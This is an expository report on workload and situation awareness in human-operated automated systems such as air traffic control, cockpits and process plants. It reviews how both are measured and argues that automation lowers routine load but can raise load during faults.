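# Workload, situation awareness and automation: how load shifts from routine work to unexpected events

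## What workload and situation awareness are, and how they are measured

Mental workload and situation awareness are concepts from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and memory that a job takes up. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers apply both concepts to people who control systems that keep running whether or not anyone attends to them, such as aircraft, power plants, cars and air traffic. Automation now does much of that work. A common view is that it reduces workload when things go to plan and increases it when something unexpected happens.

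An air traffic controller is in charge of one sector, a block of airspace, on a quiet evening. Eight aircraft are crossing it. Software passes each flight on to the next sector and keeps recalculating when it will reach the next point on its route, so the controller mostly watches and occasionally talks to a pilot. Then the software stops updating, and the old times stay on the screen with nothing to mark them as out of date. The controller has to notice this, work out the true times, telephone the neighbouring sectors to hand flights over by voice, and keep apart two aircraft whose paths cross. There are still only eight aircraft, but each now needs far more attention than it did ten minutes ago. How much more depends partly on what the controller already knew about that aircraft.

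### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used definition of situation awareness, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. She set it out at length in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994).

- Level 1 is perception of the relevant things in the surroundings. The controller sees two aircraft at the same altitude, with their speeds and headings.
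- Level 2 is comprehension of what those things mean for the operator's goals. The controller grasps that the two paths converge, and that the times on the screen are out of date.
- Level 3 is projection into the near future. The controller foresees that the two aircraft will pass too close in about six minutes unless one of them turns.

People can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. In Endsley's example, a novice plant operator may read every instrument as well as an experienced colleague but still be unable to combine the readings to judge which component is failing. She also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. On her reading, the crew's decision followed reasonably from their mistaken belief that the approaching aircraft was hostile.

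Awareness is also distinct from performance, although the two tend to go together. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between them. That is about what one should expect, since a pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still fly badly, or understand very little while the autopilot flies well. The second case matters for automation because good results in routine operation are then no evidence that anyone is following what is going on.

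Air traffic controllers say they have "lost the bubble" when extreme load or distraction leaves them with no working picture of the traffic. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist writing in the same volume as Endsley, argues that this is much rarer than having a wrong picture. If he is right, the typical operator with poor awareness does not feel lost, which is a problem for any measure that relies on asking people how aware they are.

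Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, call Endsley's theory dominant but say the field has no universally accepted definition. Some rival models treat awareness as something a team shares. Others locate it in the whole system of people, instruments and software, so no one person needs to have all of it. The experiments on automation mostly test individuals and use Endsley's levels, so this report uses the term in her sense, but it returns to the system view as an objection to how researchers score awareness.

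### Taskload and mental workload

Taskload is the demands that work places on a person. An observer can measure it by counting aircraft handled, alarms or actions per minute. Mental workload is the mental effort those demands require of a particular person at a particular moment. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, distinguishes the two because they are only loosely related.

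Load is hard to measure even by counting. In the 1960s a researcher named Arad built formulas for the load of a sector from the number of aircraft, the time each spends there, the sector's area, the average separation and several other variables. Hurst and Rose later watched controllers at 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York. How busy the controllers looked was related to the peak number of aircraft, but not to modified versions of Arad's load factors. Looking busy is also a poor guide to workload, since a controller who is working out a conflict may sit still.

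Operators also adapt to rising taskload. In a study by Sperandio that the National Research Council relies on heavily, controllers who faced an unexpected rise in traffic spent less time on each aircraft, and their workload did not rise in proportion to their taskload. Controllers can also change the taskload itself, for instance by putting aircraft into holding patterns.

The same task leaves an expert with more spare attention than a novice, which weakens the connection further. Experts can recognise familiar patterns. Endsley draws on studies of chess players and fire commanders who classified a situation almost at once and recalled the matching response from long-term memory, with little deliberation. An expert controller can treat six aircraft descending towards one airport as a single familiar arrangement, while a novice has to hold six positions, six altitudes and six speeds in working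 memory, the small, short-term store people use to hold and combine information. Well-practised actions also need little attention, so an expert can issue a standard instruction while thinking about something else.

Confidence probably matters as well. The National Research Council describes a study by Bisseret in which experienced controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when they detected two aircraft on conflicting courses. The trainees were less sure. Controllers who are unsure about a pair of aircraft presumably have to keep checking it, although Bisseret's result does not establish this.

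Low taskload does not guarantee low workload. Work by Warm and colleagues, summarised by the National Research Council, found that people rate the workload of watching for a rare event that could come at any time about as high as that of problem solving and decision making. Researchers had long assumed that such watching was easy as well as dull. A quiet evening may be more demanding for a controller than it looks.

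### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function formerly carried out by a human. This definition covers everything from a warning light to a self-flying aircraft, so comparing systems requires finer distinctions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages. The level of automation at each stage is how much the machine does. The examples below apply this scheme to air traffic control.

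| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The display highlights aircraft as they enter the sector | The display hides every aircraft that the software classes as irrelevant |
| Analysing it | The display extends each aircraft's path a few minutes ahead | Software computes which pairs will come too close, and when |
| Choosing an action | Software lists several possible manoeuvres | Software picks one, which goes ahead unless the controller objects |
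| Carrying it out | Software drafts the instruction for the controller to send | Software transmits the instruction |

The levels at different stages are largely independent. A system can detect every conflict by itself and leave the choice of manoeuvre entirely to the controller.

Later researchers combined stages and levels into one quantity, the degree of automation. One system has a higher degree than another if it works at a higher level within the same stage, reaches a later stage at the same level, or does both. This only ranks systems, so it makes no sense to call one 60% automated or twice as automated as another. Some pairs cannot be ranked, such as software that analyses everything but suggests nothing and software that analyses a little but also suggests a manoeuvre. Researchers can still use the ranking to test the routine-failure trade-off, the claim that more automation helps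 more in normal running and hurts more when it fails.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each choice of automation stage and level by its effects on people. The first two effects they list are mental workload and situation awareness, so the argument about automation depends on measuring two things that nobody can observe directly.

### Measuring workload

The most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which measures workload rather than taskload, despite its name. Operators rate their own experience during the work or immediately afterwards. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started with ten possible contributors to workload and used ratings from 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort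 and frustration.

The operator rates each scale from 0 to 100. The operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, so the six weights add up to 15, and

overall workload = (sum of each weight × its rating) ÷ 15.

Suppose a controller rates mental demand 80 with a weight of 5, time pressure 70 with a weight of 4, effort 60 with a weight of 3, performance 30 with a weight of 2, frustration 40 with a weight of 1, and physical demand 10 with a weight of 0. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives 960, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 64.

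Hart, who developed the index, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), and judged it reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences that experimenters cared about. Assessments by others are less favorable. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert review of questionnaires for research on people and robots, reports that the original 1986 document tested validity but did not measure reliability or test whether the six scales belong together. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, note that earlier statistical work suggests the scales may not form a good single measure. The frustration and performance scales appeared to be the weak ones, and Helton and colleagues tried replacing both.

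A single workload rating at the end of an hour cannot separate a brief fault from the routine work around it, so it cannot show how load shifts between them. If the load during an hour with automation is 20 for 55 minutes and 90 during a five-minute fault, the average over time is about 26. An hour of steady manual work at 40 then looks much worse, although its hardest minute is less than half as demanding as the fault. This example is simplified, because people do not average their memories so neatly.

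Secondary tasks measure workload without relying on operators' opinions of it. The experimenter gives the operator an extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, with instructions to put the main job first. The operator responds to the tones with whatever attention the main job leaves over, so slower or missed responses indicate less spare capacity. Experimenters can track these changes minute by minute.

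A secondary task may mismeasure workload because attention may not be a single resource. The National Research Council observes that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to another controller. A secondary listening task may therefore show plenty of spare capacity in someone whose eyes are fully occupied. The extra task also changes the work being studied, and some operators will neglect the main task to keep up with it, whatever their instructions.

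### Measuring awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as where each aircraft is, which ones are off their assigned altitude and which pair will conflict next. The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness, and the experimenter checks the answers against what was true in the simulation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator keeps working with the displays visible and answers one question at a time. The experimenter records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. SPAM is based on the idea that operators who know where to look for information are also aware of the situation, even if they take a little longer to answer.

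*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that experimenters expected in about 86% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed its procedure properly. SPAM's rate was 64%. SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any. These figures deserve some caution because Endsley devised SAGAT and because the detection rates rest on the assumption that the expected differences were real.

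Still, one flaw she identifies in SPAM is serious for anyone studying load. Operators may put off a question until they are ready for it, so they tend to answer in calmer moments. The busiest moments, when awareness is most in doubt, go unsampled.

SAGAT needs a simulator, because nobody can freeze live traffic. Operators also get no credit for information they deliberately left on the display and could have found in a second. Stanton and colleagues similarly argue that better mental pictures tend to be more compact, so an expert's may match the details on the screen less closely than a novice's. Hitchcock doubts the answers used for scoring, because they reflect the experimenter's own version of the situation. Even an aircraft's altitude depends on whether one measures it from the ground or from sea level.

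Self-rating is the easiest method to use. The best-known form is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators score themselves on a set of scales after the session. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM. SART scores did correlate with NASA-TLX scores, partly because SART itself includes scales for how demanding the situation was and how much attention the operator had to spare. Self-ratings also follow confidence, so someone with a clear but mistaken picture of the situation will sincerely give a high score. People who performed well tend to rate their awareness higher, whether or not it was.

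*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. That seems right for simulator work, but the paper's evidence against the alternatives comes largely from Endsley's own reviews, and its evidence on SAGAT's reliability is thin and inconsistent.

### What the evidence has to settle

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) remark in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that little research had examined the relationship between the two. It sounds obvious that load degrades awareness, but a fair test needs a measure of each that does not also capture the other, which rules out SART and makes SPAM doubtful.

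To test whether automation moves load from routine work to unexpected events, an experimenter has to include a fault and measure load separately during routine work and during the fault.

Taskload counts are of limited help in determining what operators can still control after a fault occurs or, better, before it occurs, because the operators' own choices produce part of the taskload being counted.

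## Why limited attention and memory make workload erode awareness

The argument that a heavy workload erodes situation awareness is based on the claim that people have a limited capacity for mental work, and that keeping track of a situation uses the same capacity as their other tasks. If so, operators who get busier have less capacity left for monitoring, and their awareness suffers even if they never decide to neglect it.

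### One pool of effort

Many earlier theories of attention assumed a bottleneck, a stage in the brain that can deal with only one thing at a time. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, instead proposed a general limit on mental work. In his model, most mental activities need both information, such as a symbol on a screen, and effort, which he also calls attention or capacity. Effort comes from a single limited supply that people can divide fairly freely among several activities. An activity can fail because too little effort is available or because the effort went to something else.

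People only partly control where their attention goes, because a sudden movement or the sound of their own name draws it whatever they intend. They also have limited control over how much effort they make. Kahneman compares the mind to an electricity supply, where a person chooses to switch on a toaster but the toaster determines how much power it draws. As an informal test, he suggests multiplying 83 by 27 in your head, then imagining that your life depends on remembering the digits 7, 2, 5 and 9 for ten seconds. He argues that even then, nobody can work as hard on the digits as on the multiplication.

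He and two colleagues tried a milder version in the laboratory. They rewarded or penalised people by either two or ten cents a trial on an easy task and a harder one, and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The larger stake made a marginal difference on the easy task and none on the harder one, while task difficulty made a large difference. Kahneman admits that this is far from conclusive, and eight extra cents may not motivate anybody much. But if he is right, telling an operator to concentrate harder will not achieve much.

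In the model, people put in more effort as the main task gets harder, but not enough to keep up with the demand, and the shortfall grows. Meanwhile, their spare capacity shrinks. This is the effort that normally goes into monitoring their surroundings, and Kahneman thinks some of it is at work even in a relaxed person with nothing to do. Monitoring therefore begins to suffer well before the person reaches any absolute limit. Researchers can detect this early decline with secondary tasks, such as responding to tones.

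### When extra effort helps

In 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow asked how performance changes as a task receives more resources, by which they meant processing effort, memory and communication channels. *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) reproduces their idealised curve. The person achieves nothing until resources reach a minimum, at which point performance jumps to a basic level. Performance then climbs as resources increase, perhaps with a pause where the next improvement needs a further minimum amount, and finally levels off.

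The task is resource-limited where the curve rises, so more effort improves performance. It is data-limited where the curve is flat, and more effort changes nothing because the person is already getting everything possible out of the available information. Kahneman gives the simplest case, a signal too faint to make out with any amount of attention.

Most tasks have both regions, which helps explain why extra load sometimes appears to do no harm. An operator on the flat part of the curve can divert some effort elsewhere without performing worse, until they reach the part that slopes.

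The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. The air traffic controller whose software has stopped updating needs another source of information, because looking harder at the old times will not correct them. A second controller has correct times on the screen but has been too busy to read them. Taking some work away would help the second controller but do little for the first.

### Why two visual tasks clash

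A single pool of effort cannot fully explain why tasks interfere with each other, as Kahneman acknowledged. Tasks also interfere when they need the same mental structures. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens describes comparing more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. People tended to manage both tasks better when the tasks used different mental structures, and making one task harder sometimes had no effect on the other. If both tasks drew on a single pool, the harder task should have left less effort for the other.

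Wickens concluded that there are several separate resources. His model divides them in four ways:

- Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Spatial material uses different resources from verbal material.
- Seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- Within vision, the sharp focal vision that people need for text and symbols is separate from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and registers movement and orientation.

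He also turned this into a simple score for how badly two tasks will interfere. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four divisions on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

Suppose a controller watching traffic on the radar also has to take in a short message. Both tasks are easy, which gives 2 points. If the message is text on a screen, both tasks involve perception, are visual and need focal vision, which adds 3 points for a total of 5. If a colleague reads the message aloud, the tasks overlap only in perception, and the total is 3. Listening still takes some attention, but the controller can keep watching the traffic.

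Horrey and Wickens tested a version of the model on drivers in a simulator. The roads had three levels of difficulty, and the drivers also did an extra task, presented by sound, on a display at eye level or on a lower display. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the extra task worsened responses to unexpected hazards, and for 92% of the variation in performance on the extra task. Both figures are high, but they come from only nine combinations of road and display, which is a limited test of the model.

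The model predicted lane keeping poorly, and Wickens gives two reasons. Drivers can stay in their lane using ambient vision while looking down at a display, which that version of the model left out. They also put steering first, at the expense of other tasks. An observer who judged these drivers by their steering alone would have missed the effect on hazards.

Wickens cautions that the model can rank designs by how much interference to expect, but cannot show whether the resulting performance is good enough. The model also matters mainly in overload, when two tasks together demand more than the person can give.

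### How load damages each level of awareness

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) named attention and working memory as the critical limits on acquiring and interpreting the information that awareness needs. Workload affects each of her three levels of situation awareness differently.

Perception suffers because a busy operator looks at things less often. A made-up example shows how quickly this can get worse. An operator has eight displays to watch, and each needs 3 seconds. With nothing else to do, the operator gets back to every display after 24 seconds. If other tasks take up a share *u* of the operator's time, then

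time between looks at the same display = 24 ÷ (1 − *u*) seconds.

Suppose also that a fault can begin at any moment, and that the operator has to see it within 60 seconds.

| Time taken by other tasks | Time between looks | Average wait before the operator sees a fault | Faults seen too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 seconds | 12 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 48 seconds | 24 seconds | 0% |
| 75% | 96 seconds | 48 seconds | 37.5% |
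| 90% | 240 seconds | 120 seconds | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the gap between looks. At 75%, looks are 96 seconds apart, so if a fault begins in the first 36 seconds after a look, the next look is more than a minute away. Those 36 seconds are 37.5% of the gap.

The operator sees every fault in time until other tasks take up 60% of the day, and beyond that the share seen in time falls quickly. Going from idle to half busy adds 24 seconds to the gap between looks, while going from 75% to 90% busy adds 144 seconds. An operator could therefore take on a lot of extra work with no visible harm, then start missing faults after taking on a little more.

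The example underestimates how long faults can go unseen because it assumes the operator checks each display on a perfectly regular cycle. If looks at a display came at random, averaging one every 48 seconds, about 29% of faults would go unseen for more than a minute, compared with none on the regular cycle. However, the example also leaves out alarms and anything the operator might notice in peripheral vision, which would lead to faults being detected sooner.

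Comprehension suffers because people have to bring knowledge to mind before they can make sense of what they see. Adams and Pew explain this in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, drawing on research into how people understand text. People actively think about a few items at a time. They can quickly recall the rest of the current situation, but retrieving anything else they know takes effort or a strong cue. For example, a pilot on final approach who is following the glideslope (the guidance path down to the runway) will notice a change in it at once and an odd engine noise fairly quickly, but may take in very little of an unrelated radio message.

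Each task requires an operator to keep different information in limited working memory, so a busy operator has less room for anything unrelated. A controller who reads the altitude and heading of one aircraft, answers the telephone and then reads those of another may have seen everything necessary and still not realise that the two aircraft will meet. After the call, the controller also has to work out where they left off.

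Adams and Pew illustrate both problems with the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit in August 1987. On their account, air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Confusion about the taxiway, a change of runway and late weather information then took up their attention, and they took off with the flaps up. The aircraft could still have flown with the right handling. But the crew had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they mistook the trouble for windshear and responded accordingly.

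Projection should be especially vulnerable to high workload because it depends on the other two levels of situation awareness and takes additional time. Kahneman counts mental arithmetic and tasks done under time pressure among the most demanding activities, and working out where two aircraft will be in six minutes can involve both. Projection is also easy to skip because nothing on the screen changes when a controller stops thinking ahead.

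*Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* points out that flying an aircraft requires prediction because its critical variables respond with a delay. A pilot who stops predicting will meet more surprises, and Adams and Pew argue that every unanticipated event adds work because the pilot has to stop and judge how much it matters. High workload could therefore reduce prediction, and the resulting surprises would add more work. The theory does not indicate how often this happens.

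### What eases the limit

These limits apply to everyone, yet experienced operators can keep track of situations that a beginner could not. Endsley attributes this to mental models and goals, which help people get around the limits. A mental model is a person's stored understanding of how a system works. An operator with a good one can recall what a falling pressure usually leads to without working it out on the spot.

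An operator who knows what to expect needs to check fewer displays. In the display example, an operator who is 75% busy gets back to each display every 96 seconds. If that operator knows that only four of the eight can matter during the next few minutes and watches only those, the gap falls to 48 seconds. Every fault on those four is then seen in time, but a fault on any of the others goes unnoticed. Skill can shorten the gap by the same amount without leaving any display unwatched. An equally busy operator who can read a display in 1.5 seconds instead of 3 checks all eight every 48 seconds.

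Practice also makes some tasks automatic, and in Wickens's scoring an automatic task makes no demand at all.

Long-term memory is probably the greatest help in coping with limited attention and working memory. Adams and Pew think the traditional estimate that people can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, give or take two, is misleadingly low for flying an airliner, because it comes from experiments with separate and often meaningless items. The facts of a real flight are connected, and an experienced pilot has seen most of the connections before, so each item in active thought can point to a much larger body of knowledge. This is consistent with how an expert controller treats six aircraft descending towards one airport as a single arrangement.

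All of this help depends on how familiar the situation is. Adams and Pew, drawing on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describe a range of cases. A highly familiar situation calls up its meaning and the right response almost automatically. A new situation made of familiar pieces may call up several conflicting responses. A completely new one may call up nothing, so the operator has to work out what is going on by slow, conscious effort.

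An unexpected event can therefore add work and remove the operator's usual help at the same time. An expert's spare capacity during routine work is also a poor guide to how much the expert will have when something new goes wrong. Expectations can even make matters worse, as when the windshear warning at Detroit gave the crew a ready explanation that was plausible but wrong.

### Awareness takes effort too

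Workload damages awareness, but it also includes the effort of maintaining awareness, which is Adams and Pew's central point. Pilots have to look, interpret and remember to know what is going on. Adams and Pew quote a pilot's comment on older cockpits: "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on."

Part of the effort goes into managing the work itself. A pilot with several jobs to do has to remember which ones are waiting and how urgent each is, and reorder them whenever something changes. The choice is easy when one job clearly matters most. It takes the most thought when two are urgent at once and time is shortest, because attending to either job delays the other and the pilot has to look for a compromise that keeps the flight safe.

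The eight displays show that awareness can rise with workload as well as fall. To see every fault within a minute, the operator must look at the displays for at least 24 seconds of each minute, or 40% of the time. Suppose two operators each spend half their time on other work. One spends another 40% on the displays, so is busy 90% of the time and sees every fault within a minute. The other spends only 10% on the displays, so is busy 60% of the time and sees three-quarters of the faults too late. If time spent working is a rough measure of workload, the operator with the higher workload has much better awareness.

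How workload relates to awareness therefore depends on where the load comes from. More work on other tasks tends to reduce awareness, while more effort spent on monitoring tends to improve it. Both kinds of load will be present in a group of operators, so the correlation between measures of workload and awareness could be positive, negative or close to zero. Awareness can also be poor when load is very low, if the operator's attention has drifted.

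For the same reason, a workload score alone is not enough to determine what help an operator needs. An overloaded operator who is well informed needs fewer tasks, but one who has spare capacity and is looking in the wrong place needs better cues about where to look, and reducing their workload might not help.

Awareness can be fragile and takes time to rebuild, according to the 1993 conference whose proceedings Gilson and colleagues edited. An operator who lets it slip in a quiet period, when saving effort can seem sensible, may have to rebuild it during a fault, when there is much less time.

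### Do these concepts explain anything?

Some critics doubt that attentional resources exist in any useful sense. David Navon, who had earlier helped develop the mathematical theory of multiple resources, asked in *Resources* (1984) whether the idea was a "soup stone". In the folk tale, a traveller promises to make soup from a stone, but the stone adds nothing and the villagers supply all the vegetables. Navon wrote that resource theory may likewise be "excess baggage" if it fails to explain and predict what people do.

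A resource theorist can explain any result after the fact by saying that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different ones if they don't. Because this account fits either result, it doesn't explain why the tasks did or didn't interfere. Sanders (1997), in *A summary of resource theories from a behavorial perspective*, writes that the predictions of a single pool had failed, but that a theory of multiple resources risks becoming a loose collection of faculties. The number of proposed resources has grown, and Wickens cites work by Boles that distinguishes 17 resources, including 14 for perception alone.

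Wickens has a partial answer. He included a division in his model only if it matched both a known division in the brain and a choice designers face, such as whether to use speech or text. These rules stop him from inventing a new resource for every awkward result, and they allow predictions before an experiment begins. In the driving study, the model did very well on hazards but failed on lane keeping. Wickens attributed that failure partly to a missing resource, because the model had not separated focal from ambient vision. Researchers had described that distinction years earlier, so he did not invent it to explain this result, but the revised model should still be tested on a new prediction.

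The practical claim about workload depends only partly on how the debate over resource theory is settled. The display example requires only that people cannot look closely at two places at once, and a bottleneck would harm awareness in the same way as a shortage of mental resources. Explanations of comprehension and projection rely more on the theory because nobody can observe the competition directly, so Navon's objection has more force there.

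Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the criticism to situation awareness. They define a folk model as an everyday explanation in technical language. It substitutes one label for another instead of breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure, it is hard to prove wrong, and people soon apply it far too widely. Their main example was complacency about automation, but they suspected that situation awareness was a folk model too. Saying that a crew crashed because they lost situation awareness may only mean that they did not know about the hazard that killed them.

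Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had proposed the scheme of automation stages and levels, replied in 2008. They argued that situation awareness is distinct from attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance, and that researchers can measure it. They also proposed that a theory in this field should predict performance, specify the conditions in which its predictions are better or worse, and lead to design recommendations that others can test.

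Their argument is the stronger one for experiments. People can fail a SAGAT test and still perform well, so awareness is more than a new name for performance. The criticism is much harder to answer in accident investigation, where nobody froze the displays and the investigator already knows the outcome. It helps to follow Adams and Pew, who use "situation awareness" only for what a pilot actually knew, not for what the pilot ideally should have known. An investigator who does the same has to state which fact the crew lacked, and can then ask why.

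Other researchers accept some of the criticism but attribute the problem to the focus on individuals. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, argues that he had tacitly adopted one approach to awareness and was therefore bound to question the whole concept. It proposes instead that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. That view would spare the crew some blame, but it would still be necessary to find out what each of them had seen.

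Because load and awareness affect each other, the theory is hard to test, and the 2008 reply does not solve this problem. Defenders of the theory can explain a fall in awareness under rising load by saying that the operators ran short of capacity, and can explain steady awareness by saying that the operators worked harder to maintain it. To make the theory testable, defenders need to say in advance how close the operators are to their limit and measure effort separately. Operators near their limit have almost no effort left to add, so the theory predicts that a further rise in taskload will reduce their awareness, their performance of the other work, or both. An experiment in which neither fell would be strong evidence against the theory.

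## Why automation lowers routine load and can raise it in unexpected events

People have limited attention, so a machine that takes over part of their work should leave them more for the rest. It usually does when things go to plan. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, makes the best-known argument that the same machine can make a fault harder to deal with. The paper deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and includes some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one might expect.

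Wiener and Curry had already raised doubts about automation in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), writing that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a function but whether they should. Bainbridge then explained, step by step, how removing work from operators could leave them less able to do the work that remained.

### What designers leave to the operator

Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

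Designers can also automate only the tasks they can specify as rules, so the operator keeps the rest. These remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about how to support. Typically the operator has to monitor the automation and, if it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on what they are watching. She concludes that alarms have to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults. Somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail, and an operator who has seen the system work properly for months will probably not be looking. Making operators keep a written log is a traditional way to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what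 they are.

She admits that manual control only partly solves this problem. Operators who run a process by hand will notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for the job, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other readings.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". A computer can decide faster than a person, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose decision to accept when the operator and the computer disagree.

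Her point seems too strong as a general rule. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft are converging without being able to reproduce the software's calculations. It applies better where a wrong decision looks much like a right one until its effects appear. In either case, the person watching needs to know the work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later restatement, likewise notes that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

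### Lost skill and a missing picture

Taking over requires the skills that automation has left unused. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Judging how much to adjust and when is a skill that fades without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be an inexperienced one.

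Such an operator cannot trust a correction without waiting to see its effect. If the reading then looks wrong, the operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was a bad one. Every misjudged correction also needs another to undo it, which adds to the workload. By this point something has probably already gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and less load than usual.

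Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argues that operators develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. People retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Former manual operators still monitored the automated plants of her day, and she worried that these plants depended on skills that later generations would never acquire.

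Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge thought that operators mostly keep in mind the results of earlier thinking, such as predictions about the process and decisions about what to do next, with little raw data. This understanding takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, though nobody had measured how long they needed. An operator who must act within a minute or two of an alarm can't do the same and has to decide on very little information. In Endsley's terms, that operator may have perceived the alarm and a few readings but has had no time for comprehension or projection.

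Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank springs a leak that grows by one litre a minute every minute, the automatic control keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve, which can supply up to 30 extra litres a minute. After half an hour the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have wondered why it needed opening further and further. In the China Airlines accident of 1985, the autopilot similarly held a Boeing 747 on course after an engine lost power, until the autopilot reached the limit of its control.

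For this reason Bainbridge wanted automation to detect unusual changes in its own corrections and to fail obviously. A gradual decline is harder for an operator to notice, even though people usually admire a system that gets gradually worse instead of stopping.

### Help at the wrong time

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with automation that can no longer handle a situation, but automation that works as designed can also add work. Earl Wiener called this "clumsy automation". *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) traces the term to Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), a study of Boeing 757 crews who had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload. Woods and Patterson define it as automation that helps when there is little to do and adds burdens when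 there is a lot to do or when mistakes matter most.

Suppose a pilot enters a route into the flight computer before take-off. The computer follows it for hours and saves the crew many small corrections. Shortly before landing, air traffic control assigns a different runway. The pilot has to find the new approach in the computer, enter it and check what the computer will do, while also slowing the aircraft and answering the radio. The computer has saved the crew a lot of work, but mostly during the cruise, when they had time to spare.

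An observer can easily miss the mental work that automation requires. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, wrote that automated cockpits require less physical, observable work but demand much planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that a faster tempo increases the need for mental work and often brings time pressure and uncertainty that make the work harder.

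Some of the extra work comes from finding out what the automation is doing. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. Bainbridge thought if operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and a speed people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

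Having automation explain itself may not solve the problem. Woods and Patterson describe expert systems, programs that used stored knowledge to diagnose faults and then explained each diagnosis. This worked well enough on problems that did not change over time. During a real fault, however, the explanation arrived when the operator was already busy with several other things, and relating it to the other displays became one more task. Operators ignored the system. Nuclear power companies had a similar experience with automated fault diagnosis in the early 1980s, and abandoned it because it added to the flood of data after a fault.

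Operators can also produce the clumsy pattern by their own choices. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people seemed willing to let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. The computer would then have done most of its work at quiet times, even though it could have helped at busy ones.

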